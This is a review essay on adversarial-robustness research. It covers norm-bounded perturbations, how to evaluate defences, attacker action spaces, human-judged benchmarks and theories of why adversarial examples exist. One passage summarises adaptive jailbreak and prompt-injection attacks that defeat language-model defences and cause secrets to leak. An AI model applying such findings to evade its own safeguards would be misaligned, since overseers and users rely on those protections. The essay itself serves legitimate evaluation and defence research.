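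Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed how much the choice of attack can matter. They examined a defence that gives the network 20 outputs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one real and one dummy for each. If the dummy for "cat" gets the highest score, the system still answers "cat". AutoAttack is designed to move an image away from its real class, and the easiest move is to the matching dummy, which doesn't change the system's answer. Under AutoAttack, with an $l_\infty$ bound of 8 out of 255, the defence scored 58.61%. Under an attack that took the dummies into account, it scored 29.52%. Both tests used the same threat model, so the difference came entirely from the quality of the attack.

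*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that uses planted worst-case examples as probes, and reports systematic weaknesses that standard evaluations miss. The problem extends to privacy attacks that reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares standard and adapted versions of these attacks in 156 combinations of model, attack and dataset, to test whether the protection that designers reported still holds.

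Researchers have had to learn this lesson again for language models. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded, compared with more than 95% of the adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation of language-model defences was in a worse state than evaluation of image defences had been a decade earlier.

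Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. On one model in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), one defence did better in fixed tests and another did better in adaptive tests, so a developer who saw only the fixed results might have chosen the weaker one.

A defence can survive adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements to prevent secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When an ordinary program checked each answer before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the check works against the automated attacker in that experiment, though a more inventive attacker might still get through. It also supports the 2018 paper's point that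 the best fix may be outside the model.

### Where the 2018 and 2019 recommendations agree

The checklist has more in common with the 2018 recommendations than its emphasis on worst cases suggests. Carlini and colleagues cited the 2018 paper when they acknowledged that $l_p$ bounds don't match real threats well. Their list of flaws that could completely invalidate a paper's claims also covers realism in security-motivated work, justification of bounds, and clean accuracy.

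| 2018 recommendation | 2019 checklist |
|---|---|
| Define an adversarial example and motivate the definition by at least one real system | State a precise threat model; if the motive is security, it should realistically model some adversary |
| Show that a real attacker would have to respect the limit on perturbations | Think carefully about any $l_p$ bound and justify it |
| Consider what the attacker starts from | No matching item |
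| Explain why the application can tolerate a loss of clean accuracy | Report clean accuracy |
| Avoid hardness inversion | Run the comparisons between weaker and stronger attacks |

For a paper about security, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the paper must show. The checklist requires only "some adversary" rather than a real system, and a report of lost accuracy rather than an argument for accepting the loss. Its lack of an item on starting points matters more, because a paper could satisfy the whole checklist with attacks that start from a random test image, even though no attacker would be limited to that image.

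### From small perturbations to realistic attacks

Carlini and colleagues had another reason to value $l_p$ bounds. They conceded that a model can resist small perturbations and still fail against a realistic attacker, but thought it "almost certainly the case" that a model which fails against small perturbations will also fail against realistic attackers. If so, every secure model needs to be robust within an $l_p$ bound.

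The inference works whenever a real attacker can do everything that the bound permits. Write $A_p(x)$ for the inputs within the bound around an image $x$, and $A_r(x)$ for the inputs that a real attacker starting from $x$ could submit. If $A_p(x)$ lies entirely inside $A_r(x)$, then

$$\min_{x' \in A_r(x)} \mathbb{1}\{f(x')=y\} \;\le\; \min_{x' \in A_p(x)} \mathbb{1}\{f(x')=y\}$$

because the attacker on the left has all the options of the one on the right and perhaps more. A model with a robust accuracy of 47% under the bound can't do better than 47% against this attacker. Nor does it help the defender if the attacker may choose the starting image, since that only adds options.

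People who upload digital images are in roughly this position, because they control every pixel. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models that answer questions about pictures, without access to the models' internal workings. Most of their attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In one experiment, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for one of the other nine. The four models willing to identify people failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, so in this setting a model's weakness to small perturbations also makes the deployed product vulnerable.

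The same experiment shows that the attacker's goal also matters. The models named the person the researchers had chosen in only 22% to 54% of cases. Almost any error can help an attacker hide an identity, but an attacker who wants to implicate a particular person needs the model to name that person. A low robust accuracy that counts every wrong label is therefore weaker evidence about the second attacker. A bound of 8 was also not always enough. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, and Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 for some of them.

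The inference is much weaker when the model's input isn't a picture. A program that looks for intruders on a network might receive a list of facts about each connection, such as its protocol, duration and size. An algorithm that treats these facts as numbers it can change freely can produce a connection that no computer could make. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that, in data on network intrusion and phishing, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from projected gradient descent broke rules that valid data must follow. In one domain, adjusting the examples to obey the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy, so some of the measured failures were no use to an attacker.

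Such models can still be vulnerable. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) describes tests on neural networks trained on loan applications and on network traffic from hijacked computers. Projected gradient descent searched without regard to the rules that valid inputs must obey, and it produced no valid adversarial examples for either dataset. When the researchers repaired its output to obey the rules, the networks classified the repaired examples correctly. But a different search, which took the rules into account from the start, succeeded for 97.48% of the loan applications and 100% of the traffic records.

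Malware complicates this further because its author edits a program, not the features that a detector computes from it. One edit can change several features at once, including some that the author meant to leave alone. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) proves that a successful change to the real object requires a successful change to its features. But a successful change to the features isn't enough, since there may be no working program with those features. The change to the features can also be large, because a malware author may rewrite most of a file. A detector could therefore fail an evaluation under an $l_p$ bound because of changes that no attacker can make, or pass it and still be easy to evade.

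"Almost certainly" is therefore reasonable for digital images whose pixels the attacker controls, but too strong as a general rule. Carlini and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty, noting that attackers may find it hard to control a model's input features directly in malware detection and language, and that what matters for malware is that the altered program still does its harm.

Even where $l_p$ robustness is necessary, working on it first may not be the best way to reach security. Goodfellow and colleagues intended bounded perturbations as a toy problem and hoped that solving it would help with others. Gilmer and colleagues observed that by 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly for the metric and seemed not to carry over to other threat models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, acknowledged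 that the toy problem was still largely unsolved after a decade, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if researchers can't make progress on a carefully defined problem, they have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models present. This argument is about scientific progress, so it would hold even if no attacker ever used a small perturbation. Rando and colleagues therefore asked authors to state whether they are studying real vulnerabilities or trying to improve scientific understanding, to let readers judge the work by the right standard.

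## The view that small perturbations are a question about machine learning and not security

A paper that aims only at scientific understanding doesn't need an attacker. Szegedy and others reported the first small perturbations in 2013 to describe something odd they had noticed about neural networks, and had no security motive. Gilmer and colleagues called it an "appealing alternative" for researchers to present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, since an error is worth removing even if no attacker would exploit it.

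### A toy problem that a computer can grade

Goodfellow and colleagues turned small perturbations into a benchmark in 2014. Researchers want to know how a classifier behaves on every possible image, including strange ones that nobody has photographed, but they need correct labels to check its answers. If an $l_p$ bound is tight enough, every image within that bound of a labeled image has the same correct label. Researchers call this set of images a norm ball, and a computer can check the classifier's answers anywhere in it using a single human label.

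On this view, the bound on perturbations is there to keep the correct label unchanged, not to make an attack stealthy. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations to be imperceptible. He wanted the bound to be as large as possible without changing the correct label, and would have preferred to test on all possible images if he had known how to label them.

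This aim also gives a reason to prefer one norm over another. Goodfellow took an MNIST image of a 4, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel. The noisy image was still clearly a 4, but its $l_2$ distance from the original was 4.8. He found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart, so an $l_2$ bound loose enough to include the noisy 4 would also allow a 4 to be changed into a 9. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, the noisy image was 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In this example, researchers can reuse labels over a wider range of noisy images with the $l_\infty$ norm.

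Goodfellow called the exercise a toy game and "not a current, applied security problem". He compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that biologists find convenient to study. He had hoped that some simple method would do well inside the norm balls, where researchers can measure performance, and equally well outside them, where they mostly can't. Training directly for performance inside the norm balls hadn't achieved this, so he recommended looking for methods that improve robustness indirectly, which seemed more likely to work outside them too.

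*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the 2018 critique, says the benchmark is popular because the problem fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application. This less flattering explanation is probably partly right. Convenience is a legitimate reason to choose a toy problem, but it gives no reason to expect the results to apply to other problems.

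### Rare failures and the gap between humans and machines

Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons to study robustness that don't depend on an attacker. One is to find out how badly a system can fail in an unpredictable environment. Their example of a one-in-a-billion failure shows why random testing isn't enough. The chance that a million independent trials will expose it is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0009995$$

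or just under 0.1%. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance. An algorithm that deliberately searches for failures may find one much sooner. If a powerful search fails, the tester has strong evidence that chance won't produce a failure either.

That evidence applies only to the conditions searched. A car's vision system might withstand every small change to its input pixels and still fail in fog. A search that finds a failure also doesn't show whether that failure would happen by chance every day or almost never. Assessing reliability requires both the worst case and an estimate of how often it occurs.

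The other reason is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. Carlini and colleagues noted that a model can beat people on ordinary test images and still do no better than random guessing after perturbations that would hardly trouble a person. This suggests that the model reaches its answers differently from people. Goodfellow compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

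The gap between people and computers is less clear-cut than this comparison suggests. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who see them only briefly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images, so people can apparently see some of what misleads the computer.

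Neither reason rules out a later benefit to security. In a footnote to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow, speaking only for himself, wrote that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research if it helps explain how deep networks work, and that it may eventually matter for security too.

### Two scientific results from 2019

The best-known result concerns patterns that help a classifier but mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

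$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the first average is 0.8 for "furriness" and 0.2 for a faint texture, and that an attacker can shift either feature by 0.5. Furriness can then drop to 0.3, which still indicates the right label, while the texture can drop to −0.3, which indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training teaches a network to use both features because both improve its accuracy on clean images.

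To test whether real networks rely on such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. They took a CIFAR-10 image, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. When they chose the new labels at random, a new network trained only on such images scored 63.3% on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set, compared with 10% for guessing.

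In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs, for instance, became cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and they must have contained real information about cats.

This also explains why adversarial examples often work on several networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that these patterns are the only cause of adversarial examples. They cited Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples that don't use the patterns and from which a new network can't learn anything useful.

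Gilmer had meanwhile taken the scientific path himself. Six months after the 2018 critique, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether it is surprising to find errors so close to clean images, given how often networks fail on images with random noise. They used Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a linear model with an error rate $\mu$ in this noise, the $l_2$ distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

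$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the area to its left. If the model errs on 1% of noisy images with $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, away. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that reveal its existence.

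The noisy images lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image, and the model's errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary that cuts through the sphere. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass very near the clean image.

Most of the test images that Ford and colleagues examined came close to the linear prediction, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. One exception was the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. For noisy images, a theorem gives a limit that holds for any model. With the figures above, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

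Because of this link, researchers can easily check a defence by measuring its accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken, and found that none improved this accuracy. The designers could have discovered the problem without inventing a new attack. But the link doesn't extend to every kind of disturbance, and training against small perturbations can make a model less reliable in conditions that no attacker has created. Adversarial training improved average performance on a set of common corruptions, but on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe change in contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for an ordinary network and 55.3% for an adversarially trained one.

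### Competing explanations in 2026

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. The relabelling experiment has not been refuted, but its interpretation is disputed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns that people do recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the 2019 account more directly.

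A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents features in overlapping directions. A layer that outputs 20 numbers can give only 20 features fully independent directions, so it can represent 100 features only if their directions overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, which activate few features at once. But if 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 raises "cat" by 1.

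Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed that in small artificial networks, more superposition made a network more vulnerable and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They suggested that a network can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, which would make the 2019 result compatible with superposition.

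In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) concluded more cautiously that overlap between features is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. In their artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

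Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two accounts in a network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features. This was an easy case, because Elimadi had made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started with random noise, adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions, while the images that an ordinary network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of a possible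 3,072. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image, so a small perturbation can make the network classify nearly any image as a cat.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, as the three researchers had predicted. Even the most robust had about 250, and most of the images that satisfied them still looked like noise to a person. The evidence from real networks is a correlation, since nobody trained these networks specifically to reduce the number of directions. The comparison also shows progress on the toy problem. One of the networks had a robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 under an $l_\infty$ bound of 8, compared with 47% for the best defence of 2018.

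### What this view asks of a paper

Authors who study small perturbations as a machine learning question should state that question and drop the claim that their work protects anyone. The measure then has to suit the question. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether perturbations carry useful information, so their main result was accuracy on ordinary test images. Authors who care about reliability should report results on noise, blur, fog and changes in contrast as well as on worst-case perturbations. Authors who claim that a training method makes models better in general can test it, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest, on kinds of change that they left out of training.

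A sceptic could object that this view is too lenient on authors, who can delete the word "security" and no longer have to describe an attacker, yet still benefit when readers assume that a "defence" against "attacks" must protect something. The vocabulary does encourage that assumption. Carlini and colleagues used the word "defense" for work with any motive, for simplicity, and explained the choice in a footnote.

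Authors who take this view still need sound experiments. Carlini and colleagues required a precise threat model and adaptive attacks whatever the motive, because a weak attack leads to a wrong answer to a scientific question too. These authors are excused only from showing that the threat is realistic, which is fair if they don't claim that it is.

The worry that readers will draw conclusions about security is harder to dismiss, and deleting a word won't resolve it. Authors should say that their results don't show that any system is safer, as Goodfellow did in his lecture. They should also state the scientific question they are studying. If a paper proposes another training method and reports a two-point gain in robust accuracy, it should explain what that gain reveals about how networks learn. Otherwise, it has the structure of a security paper without the justification. Ford and colleagues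 addressed the security inference directly, writing that models aren't secure as long as they make mistakes on randomly corrupted images.

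## Which inputs count and where the attacker starts

Authors who claim to improve security have to say which inputs their attacker could submit. Gilmer and colleagues called this set the attacker's action space and described five versions of it. The versions differ in what a person viewing the input must recognise or fail to notice, and in who picks the attacker's starting input.

### Five action spaces

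| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | Chance: the attacker gets a random input | No compelling case in 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Chance, as above | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
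| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | The attacker | Command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | The attacker | Spam, malware, banned images |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate can't substitute another match, because the viewers want this one, but they will accept a cropped picture or one re-filmed from a television screen. Real pirates use both tricks. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person is in a similar position, since the pictures must still clearly show that person.

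Unlike the pirate's viewers, who are accomplices, the people nearby in the non-suspicious case would stop the attack if they noticed it. Gilmer and colleagues imagined a group of banned people trying to get any one member into an area where cameras check faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. The person who tries can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, however little it resembles their own. A limit on the size of the change would therefore make no sense.

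Spammers who send advertisements as pictures often draw the whole picture, so there is no original to measure a perturbation from. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's camera check has even more freedom, because nobody is watching. The thief still has to make something physical to hold up to the camera, but the 2018 paper treats that as a separate limit.

These spaces can't easily be ranked from strict to loose. A re-filmed boxing match looks suspicious even though its content is preserved, while a good mask can completely hide the wearer's face without arousing suspicion. A defence that works in one space may therefore fail in another.

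The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable case, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no real product with an attacker who needed changes to be indistinguishable. Attackers who alter stop signs, the usual example, don't need this either. Subtlety often helps attackers by giving them deniability or more time before anyone notices. But if an invisible change doesn't work, they can try a visible one or start from a different input.

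Four months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, proposed a case that they thought fitted perfectly. Some new ad blockers use a neural network to recognise advertisements by their appearance on the page. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. It can download the blocker and study it, and it doesn't want the user to notice anything. Tramèr and colleagues misled seven visual ad detectors with a 100% success rate. In one attack, a picture that one Facebook user posted made the blocker hide another user's harmless post.

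This is a good answer on the starting point, which the advertiser can't change. It is less convincing on invisibility, because an advertiser would presumably accept a faint pattern that readers could see but didn't mind. The researchers also devised the attacks themselves. In the actual contest between Facebook and ad blockers, Facebook was disguising the code of its pages, not changing the pictures.

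### Choosing among many starting points

Suppose a filter misses each banned image with a probability of 10%. An attacker who has to use one random image succeeds 10% of the time. A troll who only wants to get something offensive onto the site can try 20 images, and if the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Halving the filter's miss rate to 5% only reduces the troll's chance to 64%. To bring that chance down to 10%, the filter would have to miss about one image in 190. Robustness to small perturbations doesn't help, because the troll never alters an image.

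Some users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, try to fool it for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected successful examples from Twitter, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Limiting attempts changes the figures considerably. If the site bans an account the first time it catches a forbidden image, each account gets one try at 10%, and a troll with five accounts has a 41% chance. Large sites make even using five accounts difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's defence against spam as four layers, the last of which is the classifier that examines the content. The earlier layers look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and activity unlike that of ordinary users. The first layer blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time. Blocked attackers usually can't tell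 which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. None of this helps when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, as an ad blocker does, because the attacker can test images there without limit.

The calculation also assumes that the filter's errors are independent, which they rarely are. If the troll's 20 images are near copies, the filter will probably catch all of them or miss all of them, and the chance of success stays close to 10%. With four groups of five near copies, the chance is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. But correlated errors help the troll later, because once one image gets through, others like it probably will too. An evaluator therefore can't work out the risk from the miss rate alone. It would be better to assemble sets of 20 images like those a troll might collect, and count the sets in which the filter misses at least one.

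### Pixel distance and human perception

For attackers who do have to avoid notice, the usual $l_p$ bound is a poor model of what people can see. Suppose the digit 1 is drawn as a white bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Moving the bar one pixel to the right is barely visible, but it turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. The $l_\infty$ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the $l_2$ norm is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. The 4 and the 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST were only 2.83 apart in $l_2$ distance, so an $l_2$ bound that allowed this shift would also allow an attacker to replace that 4 with that 9.

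Conversely, a perturbation that is small under an $l_p$ norm can greatly change what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can do this.

Choosing a different norm doesn't solve the problem. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and asked them to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. They recruited 68 participants and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Some of the changes moved a fixed number $s$ of colour values by the same amount $a$. The norm of such a change is

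$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

for any $p$ above zero. If people noticed changes according to one of these norms, two changes with the same $s$ would become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ was. For the cat, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in two ways. When the values were scattered at random, the median participant noticed at a strength of 62. When they were around the cat's eyes, it took only 37.

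Other measures, including one based on a neural network, didn't fit the participants' judgements either. The rarely used $l_3$ norm came closest. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had found in an earlier experiment, described in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, that people could put two altered thumbnails in different categories even when both were the same distance from the original.

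Participants in the 2019 study could look back at the original photograph, but someone scrolling through a website usually can't, and might accept changes that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about indistinguishable perturbations than about inputs that only have to look harmless.

These findings undermine papers that rely on the bound to model stealth, but not Goodfellow's own reason for it, which was to keep the correct label unchanged. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

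The choice of norm also affects which perturbations a defence resists. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against $l_\infty$ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts. It adds that some attacks, such as fake eyeglasses and stickers, are hard even to describe mathematically.

### Testing a digit classifier outside its bound

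In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues to see what happens when an attacker only has to preserve content. Background changes cut the model's accuracy to 0%. Gilmer and colleagues had in mind a harasser whose pictures must still show a certain person, and used "still clearly the same digit" as a stand-in for that requirement.

The changes were so large that an $l_p$ bound loose enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. Training the model with a larger bound therefore couldn't have fixed the problem, because the images within that bound would not all have had the same correct label.

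A cruder attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's weights, design or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. If every line had the same independent chance of success, a median of 6 would correspond to about 11% per line, close to the rate for the filter in the example above. Banning users after one failed attempt would make this attack much less useful without making the classifier any less fragile.

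Although MNIST digits are very different from intimate photographs and nobody has a motive to scribble on them, the test is informative because it favoured the defender in one respect. The attacker had to start from a given image and keep its content, whereas trolls and spammers have more freedom.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months after the critique, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) proposed a benchmark with no norm, a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles. They pointed out that the usual tests cover almost none of the possible inputs. By their formula, images within an $l_\infty$ bound of 16 around the ImageNet test images make up about one in $10^{47{,}354}$ of all images of that size. (The paper prints $10^{4{,}494}$, apparently a slip.) The figure exaggerates the gap because nearly all the other images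 are meaningless static, but they also include every new photograph that someone might take.

The rules dealt with the labelling problem by paying people:

1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean images, but as often as it likes on attacks.
2. The organisers publish the model and its code.
3. Attackers may submit any image they like, whether they photographed it, rendered it or edited it, up to ten a day per team.
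4. At least three people examine each image. It counts only if all of them are sure that it shows one of the two and not the other, and if the object is real, complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture.
5. A single confident error on such an image breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

These rules favour the defender. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explained that they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so they excluded anything ambiguous, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

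The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. They knew this would prove little, and their paper gave a three-line "defence" that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1. The real test would be the second phase, when attackers could respond to each defence.

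According to the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an ordinary network scored 92.2% on the rotations and shifts but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three. These scores cover only the 80% of images on which each model was most confident. The organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but it apparently never began. The page still lists the warm-up as under way, and code was last uploaded in September 2020, according to a listing of the repository, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

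Researchers solved the part of the contest with fixed attacks in 15 months, and nobody found out whether any model could withstand attackers who could submit whatever they liked. The organisers gave no reason for stopping, so we can't conclude that the rules were unworkable. But such a contest needs prize money, a review board and a standing panel of judges, which makes it much easier to abandon than a script that computes a norm.

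### People as judges

A later competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also used human judges but had attackers start from given images. Entrants submitted programs that altered the images. For the final round, the organisers ran these programs on 5,000 private images, and people scored the results on whether they kept their original meaning and looked good.

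"Unrestricted" has taken on a narrower meaning since the bird-or-bicycle contest. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified image that keeps its label and doesn't look altered. The attacker may ignore $l_p$ bounds but must still start from a given image and avoid notice.

They tested whether six published attacks met this definition. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real images and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass, an attack's images had to average within 0.2 points of the real ones. None came close. The best attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real images in the same session, and fooled the target model only 8% of the time. The attack that fooled the model most often, at 92%, averaged −1.69. The target model had been adversarially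 trained, which may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes.

Automated substitutes for human judges did badly. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of image quality, the attack that people found least convincing ranked first. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images. It reliably detected four of the attacks but rated only 29% of the images from the most convincing attack as modified. This is a serious weakness because convincing attacks most need checking.

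Failing this test would not trouble every attacker. The boxing pirate's viewers don't care if the colours look wrong.

### Programs and pages that must still work

For malware, researchers can define the action space without asking people what they see, because the altered program has to run and do its harm. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that the action space could include every program that compiles and delivers its payload. Malware authors choose their own starting point, and some already write viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them.

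At least two defence papers had instead limited how many entries the attacker could change in the list of features that a detector extracts from a program. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to small changes in these features, or start from a random piece of malware in the training data. Malware authors care about the features only when changing them helps. As discussed earlier, a limit on features can also be too permissive, allowing combinations that no working program has.

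Phishing pages allow a similar check. In the 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to get ten supplied phishing pages past seven detectors. They could rewrite the underlying code in any way that left the page looking the same in a browser. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers fixed the starting points and the content but didn't limit the size of the change, and they could still score every entry.

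Such checks are imperfect. A program may run correctly in a test and fail on a victim's machine, and a phisher may not mind if the page looks slightly different. But their errors concern whether the attack would work, which is what a security paper needs to evaluate.

### Are looser definitions too hard to measure?

Gilmer and colleagues conceded much of this objection. They knew of no formula for deciding whether a change preserves content. Some of the best automatic measures of similarity between images use neural networks, so researchers would be judging the robustness of neural networks with tools that may share their faults. They also saw from the large number of papers using $l_p$ bounds how much a measurable goal helps a field build on earlier results.

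Most research groups could afford to test an attack with human judges, which Fazlija and colleagues say costs about £215 per attack. But consulting people at every step of a search, or during training, is impractical because a computer may need to check millions of altered images. A norm is useful in those cases even if it describes the attacker poorly.

The objection also overstates how easy the standard measurement is. A tester has to know the correct label for an altered input and find the worst input that the rules allow. An $l_p$ bound settles the label, but the search is still hard enough that 18 defences passed their designers' tests and later failed. A wider action space makes it harder to show that a defence works, though often easier to show that it fails, as the random lines did in about six tries. Looser definitions are therefore useful for exposing weak defences, but not for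 ranking good ones that differ by a percentage point.

As a stopgap, Gilmer and colleagues proposed training a model on some kinds of content-preserving change and testing it on others. This takes almost no effort, and some evidence suggests that simple edits are a worthwhile test. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) compared six edits, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square, with seven attacks that optimise a perturbation. On three image tasks, the simple edit did better in 24%, 24% and 30% of the comparisons, mostly when the attacker had built the perturbation on a different type of network from the victim's. Optimised attacks still did better most of the time, so a model that withstands simple edits may still fail against them.

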